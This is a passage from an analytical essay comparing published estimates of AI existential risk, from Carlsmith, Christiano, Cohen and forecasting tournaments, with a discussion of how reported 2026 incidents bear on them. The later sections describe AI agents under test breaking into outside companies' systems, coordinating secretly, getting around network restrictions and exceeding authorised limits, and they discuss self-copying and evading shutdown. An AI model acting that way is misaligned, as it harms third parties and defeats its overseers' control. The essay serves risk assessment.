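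Dung's two bounds are also useful only if the same person answers both lists for the same period and the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5.1 percent is a real person's estimate of the risk by 2070, while the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is an invented person's estimate for the next few thousand years, so the two figures don't confine the risk to a narrow range.

### Takeover, mass death and a ruined future

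Estimates depend a great deal on which outcomes count as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful human choice. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Carlsmith would normally count that world as disempowerment, which he gave a 95 percent chance of being a catastrophe. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh pointed out that Cappelen and colleagues' definition also leaves out a future in which people survive indefinitely in misery, and they agreed.

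Christiano's estimates show how much one person's probability can differ depending only on which outcome is being estimated. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the breakdown he published in 2023. In that breakdown, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete, and the estimates cover deaths and ruined futures within ten years of building it.

| Ending | Probability |
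|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
| **Any AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| **Most humans die** | **20%** |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
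| **Humanity's future is irreversibly ruined** (22 + 9 + 15) | **46%** |

Someone could accurately quote Christiano's estimate of "the risk from AI" as 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent. The largest figure is about four times the smallest, and Carlsmith's three bridging premises together also change his total by a factor of about four.

The choice of ending affects the probability of Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise. Christiano counts every takeover as a ruined future, which amounts to giving the premise 100 percent. If the ending is instead the death of most people, his numbers imply about 50 percent (11 out of 22), or somewhat more if some takeovers kill people only after the ten years are up. Superforecasters who gave the premise a low number because they had extinction in mind may have agreed with Christiano about what a takeover would be like and disagreed only about what counts as a catastrophe.

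*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also keeps these endings apart, treating existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and giving extinction its own analysis.

Christiano's breakdown has no separate number for misalignment, so nobody can calculate how much of his optimism is about what happens afterwards. When readers questioned him, he said that if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that human-built systems take over at around 50 percent instead of 15. Human effort therefore cuts his estimate of the risk by a factor of about three. But that effort includes technical alignment work as well as containing systems that turn out badly, and he warned that "no effort" has no precise meaning. He also described all his figures as best guesses that change from day to day.

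Christiano puts the chance that humanity's future is ruined at 46 percent, and more than half of that, 24 percentage points, involves no takeover. He gives a 78 percent chance of no takeover, so about 31 percent of those futures are still ruined. Preventing every takeover would therefore lower the 46 percent only to about 31, if the futures saved faced the same dangers as the rest. Carlsmith's premises leave out nearly all of this remaining risk.

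*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the chance of each type of catastrophe with and without a loss of control over AI, then the chance that humanity recovers from it. It concludes that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if people keep control as if they lose it. Christiano's numbers give a 31 percent chance without a takeover and 100 percent with one, because he counts every takeover as permanent ruin. At least part of the difference between the two results comes from how each model handles recovery.

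### Cohen's routes around a dangerous system

Cohen wrote *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* for the Future Fund contest that Froolow entered in 2022. He estimates the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at any time if somebody deploys AGI by 2070. He starts from an earlier paper in which he argues that, under six assumptions, a sufficiently advanced AI agent that plans over the long term would kill everyone. He then lists the ways people could avoid building or releasing such an agent and adds up their chances, instead of multiplying the probabilities of steps towards disaster.

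| Route to survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Every relevant country outlaws dangerous agents, and governments enforce the laws | 20% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using conventional weapons, spyware or weaker AI | 15% |
| A small group stops everyone else, using a very advanced AI that avoids the six assumptions | 13% |
| Almost nobody is careless enough to run such an agent, even where it is legal | 3% |
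| People run very advanced agents carelessly, but at least one assumption fails for every agent | 10% |
| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. Cohen says "at least" because he chose numbers more optimistic than his real views, and because adding the routes' probabilities assumes that no two routes would work in the same future. If the routes were independent, more than one would sometimes work, and the chance that all fail would be about 52 percent.

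He chose generous numbers so that optimists would have little to object to. He gives a 35 percent chance that some small group tries to stop everyone else by surveillance or force, and a 28 percent chance that one tries and succeeds. These figures imply that an attempt to control every well-funded programmer on Earth would have an 80 percent chance of success. He doubts that any existing organisation has the ambition to try.

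Cohen's estimate for laws is an example of correlated steps. He gives separate chances that the needed laws pass in a dozen places, including 60 percent for the United States, 75 percent for China and 90 percent for the European Union, plus a 50 percent chance that one particular researcher finds nowhere to continue the work. Multiplied as if they were independent, these 13 numbers give about 0.1 percent. Cohen puts the chance that all the needed laws pass at 30 percent, about 300 times higher, because he hopes that whatever persuaded one government would persuade the others. A chance of 30 percent is possible, since the least likely condition has a 50 percent chance, but almost all of it depends on that hope.

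The last route works only if an assumption fails for every advanced agent, because a single exception could be catastrophic. Cohen gives a 40 percent chance that his second assumption fails for at least 40 percent of advanced agents, but only a 5 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent.

Cohen's estimated chance of survival is 61 percent, and about four fifths of that (48 points) comes from people preventing deployment. In Carlsmith's model, most of the doubt about whether anyone would deploy a misaligned system falls under High-impact failures. Some of the laws that would prevent deployment might fit better under Incentives, since people have little reason to build a product that could send them to prison. Cohen's estimate includes no chance of recovery once someone runs a dangerous agent, which is equivalent to setting Carlsmith's Disempowerment and Catastrophe steps to 100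 percent.

This follows from the kind of AI Cohen considers, one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He expects human-level AI to pose an existential risk only by helping to build something stronger. Carlsmith's APS systems only have to outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, so many of them could try to seize power and fail. A stricter definition of the system moves doubt from the steps after deployment to the question of whether anyone will build and release one. If Carlsmith's 40 percent for Disempowerment and 95 percent for Catastrophe applied to Cohen's systems, Cohen's 39 percent would fall to 15, but Carlsmith chose those numbers for weaker AI.

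The estimate also depends heavily on the earlier paper, because Cohen treats catastrophe as certain if all six assumptions hold. A reader who thought that inference had a 60 percent chance of being right would estimate a 23 percent risk of catastrophe from the same survival routes. But Cohen thinks an agent that escapes his argument might be dangerous for other reasons, which would raise the risk.

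### Carlsmith's argument as a network

Lists of steps, whether towards catastrophe or away from it, put everything in a single line. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each factor to whatever it directly affects, and a table of each factor's probabilities for every combination of its causes. For example, rain wets the grass and also makes people less likely to run the sprinkler, which wets the grass too. A network can show both ways that rain affects the grass, which a single line of steps can't.

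Meyer's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that builds such networks from written arguments. The MTAIR project had already turned Carlsmith's report into an interactive model, presented in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Meyer wanted language models to do much of this work. Carlsmith's report is the thesis's main complex test case. In the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer explains that the report suits the method because Carlsmith gives each premise a probability, lists what it depends on and explains his reasons.

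*AMTAIR*, the chapter on the system's design, explains that the language model first extracts the claims and the arrows between them, and a person can check the result. The system then generates a question for every probability the network needs and looks for answers in the text. The number of questions grows quickly with the number of causes, since a factor with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination.

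Two details of this process could distort an estimate of AI risk. Where the text gives no probability, the system assumes maximum uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no question means 50 percent. Six steps at 50 percent multiply to 1.6 percent, the drift that Soares complained about, although Meyer calls such estimates conservative. The system also has to turn vague words into numbers. In the sprinkler example, it reads "usually don't run the sprinkler" when it rains as a probability of about 1 percent that people do. Many readers would put it at 10 or 20 percent. If a writer said that people would usually regain control after a serious AI failure, and meant that they would fail to 10 or 20 percent of the time, the same conversion would make Disempowerment, and therefore the total, 10 or 20 times too low.

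In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer presents sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) as a way to find which probabilities need careful work. Often it is enough to know whether a probability is closer to 10 or 90 percent. He leaves empirical validation of the whole approach to future work.

If Carlsmith's premises form a single chain, with each depending only on the one before, a sensitivity analysis would give the same results as simple multiplication, and Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment would be the most influential steps. A network model can add to this only if it includes more dependencies. Meyer suggests adding hidden common causes, such as a research culture that affects both AI progress and safety spending.

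The natural common cause for the bridging premises is how well people respond to misbehaving systems. Suppose a good and a poor response are equally likely. High-impact failures has a probability of 45 percent with a good response and 85 percent with a poor one, and Disempowerment has 20 and 51 percent. On average, these invented numbers reproduce Carlsmith's 65 and 40 percent, and his total of about 5 percent. But the total would be 1.8 percent with a good response and 8.6 percent with a poor one. The quality of the response would then matter about as much as moving Disempowerment alone between 14 and 67 percent.

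An estimator using a network also has to consider what happens if a step fails. Carlsmith didn't have to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe if AI systems don't disempower humanity, because his total covers a single route. In a network, the estimator has to include that probability in the final factor, and Christiano's estimates suggest it could be large.

Meyer and Dung both focus mainly on how to build an estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does too, with a conceptual model that separates the risk by pathway. Better methods make it easier to see where people disagree, but a network built from Carlsmith's report still contains his credences from April 2021.

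### The same steps under different names

The table below matches each estimator's steps to the closest of Carlsmith's premises. The last column gives the step that lowers the chance of catastrophe the most.

| Estimate | Timelines and Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures and Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (April 2021) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, equally |
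| Superforecasters (May 2023) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Disempowerment |
| Cappelen and colleagues (2026) | Technical plateau; bans agreed in advance | Alignment | Oversight; bans that follow an accident | Leaves out mere loss of political control | Equal for the moderate optimist; Alignment for the alignment fan; Cultural plateau for the cultural plateau fan |
| Christiano (2023) | Part of "no takeover" | Part of "no takeover" | Part of "no takeover" | 100% if any takeover counts; about 50% if most people must die | "No takeover" (78%), which he doesn't divide further |
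| Cohen (Future Fund contest) | Laws that remove the reason to build; nobody careless | An assumption fails for every agent | Enforced laws; small groups that stop everyone else | No reduction | People preventing deployment (48 of 61 points) |
| Meyer's network (2025) | Carlsmith's | Carlsmith's | Carlsmith's | Carlsmith's | Depends on the numbers and arrows that go in |

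## What evidence would move the disputed steps?

The published estimates differ most on whether people would stop misaligned AI systems in time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has asked forecasters what would change their minds, to find events that could narrow such disagreements within a few years. In 2026, AI systems broke into the computers of real companies during tests. These break-ins are more direct evidence about the High-impact failures and Disempowerment steps than anything the estimators had seen when they gave their numbers.

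### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, covered several kinds of global disaster, and gave experts and superforecasters incentives to share persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave AI a 12 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3 percent chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1 and 0.4 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about AI developments over the next few years.

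Dividing the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is 25 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. The groups nearly agree on that step, but their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ almost sixfold. Because a disaster that kills 800 million people is far beyond a trillion dollars of damage, we can't tell from the tournament which of the earlier steps the superforecasters doubt.

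The experts were not a random sample. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, including those who study other risks, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts may come from who agreed to take part.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. It also recruited 11 people, mainly AI safety researchers, whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues call this second group the concerned group. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of its members.

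In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly, then agree on what evidence should move them. The participants argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

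| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Somebody develops AI that beats people at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists, but people don't deploy it widely, by 2100 | 20% | 4% |

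The study defines existential catastrophe much more narrowly than Carlsmith does. Its definition covers extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under a million or world output under a trillion dollars for at least a million years. A world where AI systems hold all the power and a billion people live under them would not count. The sceptics' 0.12 percent therefore leaves out most of what Carlsmith means by disempowerment. They give mass death a higher probability, which shows that their low estimate partly reflects confidence that some people would survive. The groups' estimates for mass death still differ by a factor of 32.

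Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to recent events rather than to the sceptics' arguments. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these three had expected. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a coordinated slowdown now looked more likely. All three had changed their minds about how people would respond, and High-impact failures and Disempowerment both depend on that response. Another of the six moved some probability from extinction to takeover, which would leave Carlsmith's total unchanged.

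Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the rest barely moved. By the end of the project, participants could list the other side's best arguments about as well as the other side could. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The concerned group listed first the argument that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left it out when they described the concerned group's case. Soares makes the same argument against Carlsmith's list of steps.

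### How to score a question

Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. The institute turned 33 of them into precise questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions for about an hour's work each. Each forecaster estimated the chance of the event and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each forecaster's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event did not happen.

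They scored a question by how much its answer should reduce a forecaster's uncertainty on average. The worked figures in the study match a standard formula from information theory. For a probability *p*, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 100 percent and largest at 50 percent. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in question,

value of C = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))].

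Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 20 percent chance and thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28 percent if they did and fall to 15.7 percent if they didn't. Measured with base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she knew the answer. The difference, 0.0045, is about 2 percent of the total and similar to the scores of the concerned group's best questions.

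An event that would completely change someone's mind can still score close to zero if they think it is almost impossible. People with very low estimates also can't consistently expect to raise them much. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can see at most a 10 percent chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent already accounts for the full 0.1 percent.

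### What each group wanted to know

The first four rows are the concerned group's highest-scoring questions, and the other five are the sceptics'. The numbers in each row are medians for that row's group. The researchers calculated each median separately, so the numbers in a row may not fit together exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Uncertainty removed | Closest premise |
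|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% | Alignment difficulty |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% | High-impact failures, Disempowerment |
| An evaluator such as METR concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% | Disempowerment |
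| Experts agree on an in-principle solution to alignment | Concerned | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% | Alignment difficulty |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5 percent or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% | None in particular |
| Top superforecasters are 90 percent sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% | Catastrophe, if it means extinction |
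| AI swings or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | Sceptics | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.03% | High-impact failures |
| Developers try to disable a system worth at least 10 million dollars after it seeks power | Sceptics | 5% | 0.2% | 0.12% | 0.04% | High-impact failures |
| The United States and China join an intergovernmental AI safety body | Sceptics | 15% | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.03% | Disempowerment |

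METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The last column lists the nearest matching premises, because the participants were not working from Carlsmith's list.

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. That makes sense for people who expect misaligned systems to defeat any later human response, because only solving alignment would reassure them much. The sceptics wanted to know whether anything could kill everyone, and whether AI systems would visibly seek power. Most of the sceptics' questions concern the steps after misalignment, which the Good Judgment superforecasters also doubted.

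Little of the evidence that would move one group would also move the other. If alignment were solved, for example, the median concerned estimate would drop to 2 percent, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1 percent. On Carlsmith's premises, solving alignment should remove nearly all of the risk, whoever is estimating it. One explanation is that the sceptics didn't trust the judges of the solution, whom the concerned group would have picked. Another is that much of the risk the sceptics see doesn't come from misalignment. The median sceptic gave a 0.03 percent chance of extinction by 2100 from people misusing AI on purpose, 0.02 percent from AI causing it intentionally and 0.01 percent from AI causing it by accident. Misuse makes up about half of that total, compared with about 3 percent for the concerned group.

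Some popular topics, including faster American economic growth and a law requiring tests before deployment, scored zero for the median person in both groups. Whether the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070 scored well with the concerned group. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Very fast growth would show both that AI systems are powerful and that people can control them well enough to profit from them.

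Each group's top question was whether people who reason as they do would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their views if the alignment researchers did, and the concerned group would change theirs only a little if the superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change of mind among their peers as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up. If so, a reader can learn from these questions whom each group trusts, but not what the evidence would be.

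### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

The researchers also paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and measured how much each question should narrow the gap between them. Across the 121 pairs, the METR question narrowed it most. For the typical pair, it would close about 1 percentage point of a gap of nearly 23, or roughly 5 percent.

The pair in the middle of that ranking shows why. The sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, put the risk at 0.2 percent, while the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent.

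| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities by 2030 | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Yael's and Blake's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe would move closer together only if the dangerous abilities failed to appear. After several years without them, Yael's estimate would fall and Blake's would stay the same. If METR did find the abilities, the gap between the two estimates would widen.

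Blake's estimate is unusually hard to change, though. If METR found the abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25 percent. The ratio between the groups' estimates would fall from 250 to 25, or from 8 doublings to 4.6. The gap in percentage points would hardly change. The sceptics gave this outcome only a 1 percent chance, so it adds little to the expected convergence, but evidence of this kind could change a sceptic's estimate of a bridging premise by a large factor.

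All this relies on people knowing how they would react to events they haven't seen, and there are signs that they don't. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of what regulators were doing.

### Warning shots point both ways

The study tested the disagreement over warning shots most directly by asking about two AI disasters in a row, the second worse than the first. In the quick version, the first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do a billion dollars of damage, and the second had to be ten times as bad. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if both happened, well above the group's starting point. After an hour on a version of the same question, the group's median was 17 percent, below its starting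 point. Individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

The reversal is understandable because two disasters would have opposing effects. They would show that AI systems do serious harm, which raises the estimate for High-impact failures. They would also give governments a reason to act while people are still in charge, which lowers the estimate for Disempowerment. Someone thinking quickly may notice only the first effect. The range from 6 to 90 percent suggests that even people who generally worry about AI have no settled view of which effect is bigger, and this disagreement separates Kokotajlo from Carlsmith.

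Sceptics found it easier to say which way the evidence should move their estimates. Two such disasters would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, since they would mean that AI was more dangerous, and people worse at controlling it, than sceptics had expected. Sceptics put the chance of two such disasters by 2030 at about 0.25 percent.

### Decades or centuries

Much of the disagreement is about when things go wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance of extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. But the concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping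 the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics agree that very capable AI is coming this century, so they must expect people to stay in control of it for a long time. They argued that some important tasks may keep needing humans, as the final stages of automating driving have, and that machines may be slow to acquire physical skills. They also argued that companies and governments may decline to use powerful systems, which they thought five times as likely as the concerned group did, and that other AI systems may keep dangerous ones in check. These arguments mostly support low estimates for High-impact failures and Disempowerment by a fixed date, and are weaker support for the view that control would last.

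*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the institute published in June 2026, supports the same conclusion. The median expert on its panel expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives before 2100, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The panel uses a demanding definition, under which AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The two dates are only three years apart, so the arrival date can't explain much of a disagreement between the groups about catastrophe.

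*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by applying an algorithm to arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It finds that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. This finding fits High-impact failures and Disempowerment, which are predictions, but fits Catastrophe less well because that premise depends partly on values.

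### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR also investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

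Anthropic reported a similar problem to OpenAI's at the end of July, when it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

The developers responded by slowing down. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). After another agent got around a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably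 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

The damage was far below the trillion dollars that the High-impact failures premise requires, but what happened weakens one reason for doubting that premise. Many low estimates rely on nobody choosing to deploy a system that looks unsafe. Here the systems reached other people's computers from inside a test, without anyone choosing to deploy them. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment, and a company's caution about what it releases doesn't protect against it. Expert 8, the superforecaster who gave High-impact failures a 1 in 100,000 chance, would need another reason for such confidence.

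The incidents are weaker evidence about the systems' objectives. The testers had asked these systems to hack, and Anthropic's tests were set up wrongly, so the failure was partly about where the hacking should stop. But the July attack resembles the pattern that worries Carlsmith, because a system with the harmless goal of doing well on a test found that access to someone else's computers would help.

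One of the sceptics' own questions from 2023 comes close to describing these events. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. Pausing training and withholding a release may fall short of "disable or destroy". If they count, the median sceptic's 2023 answer implies an estimate of 0.2 percent instead of 0.12, and the median concerned participant's implies 30 percent instead of 18. Both estimates would rise by about two thirds, so the ratio between the two groups would barely change.

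### Two readings of the same events

On one reading, misaligned action has now reached real systems, and people were slow to notice. Hugging Face made the attack public a week after it ended, before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Hundreds of agents worked together, which is evidence against the hope that many separate systems would get in each other's way, though these agents all came from one developer. Trouble recurred in September, after the first pause. In between, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Also in September, the White House and six technology companies made a voluntary agreement on safety controls, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A voluntary agreement would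 do little to reassure the three participants who became less worried in 2023 because of regulators.

On the other reading, correction worked. People found the problem, contained the agents, invited scrutiny, and gave up training time and a planned product before anything had gone badly wrong. Soares and Kokotajlo would not have led anyone to expect companies in a hard commercial race to make real sacrifices for caution. These events are also the small early warnings that Carlsmith predicted.

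A simple calculation with three possible futures shows how both readings can be right. The starting probabilities and the chances of seeing incidents like those of 2026 are invented for illustration.

| Future | Starting probability | Chance of such incidents | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour stays rare | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| It is common, and people correct it | 30% | 80% | 48% |
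| It is common, and people fail to correct it | 20% | 80% | 32% |

The chance of the worst future rises from 20 to 32 percent. Among futures with common misbehaviour, the chance that people fail stays at 40 percent, because incidents are equally likely whether or not people eventually cope. The incidents alone therefore raise the estimate for Alignment difficulty but do not change the estimates for the bridging premises.

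The pauses are the evidence that bears on the bridging premises. If a response like the one in 2026 is one and a half times as likely in futures where people cope as in futures where they don't, the chance of failure given common misbehaviour falls from 40 to 31 percent. A much larger factor would be hard to defend, because the agents were still weak enough to contain, the pauses were short or open-ended, and a world that eventually loses control might well begin with a few sensible pauses. Someone who accepts both updates would put the worst future at about 25 percent, which is above where they started but below the 32 percent they would reach from the incidents alone.

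Carlsmith, his reviewers and the Good Judgment superforecasters all gave their estimates for each premise before any of this happened. The conditional answers from 2023 are a poor substitute, since the participants had proved bad at predicting their own reactions.

### Signs to watch for

Seeing whether harm grows from one generation of systems to the next could distinguish the two readings better than another incident of the same size. So could seeing who discovers failures first. If developers catch the next escape within hours, that would support a lower estimate for High-impact failures, while a string of failures that outsiders discover would support a higher one.

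How much a pause costs the developer matters more than how many pauses there are. A two-week training delay costs little compared with the revenue from a leading model. If a developer kept a finished, profitable system off the market for a year while a competitor sold a similar one, that would be much stronger evidence that people can correct these problems when doing so is expensive.

A drop in incidents could mean that more capable systems are hiding what they do, as Carlsmith warned. Controlled tests help because the testers know what happened. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes one such test. With OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29 percent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6 percent.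 Astra may be more inclined to overstep, or only better at completing attacks that both models attempted. The first explanation would raise estimates for Alignment difficulty, and the second would raise those for High-impact failures and Disempowerment.

Direct evidence on Disempowerment is the hardest to get, because the premise applies only after a trillion dollars of damage. The best available substitute is how completely people regain control after smaller failures: whether they find every copy of an escaped system, how long that takes, and whether the systems resist. If people discovered a system, tried to shut it down and failed to remove it, that would raise the sceptics' lowest estimates more than any argument they heard in 2023.
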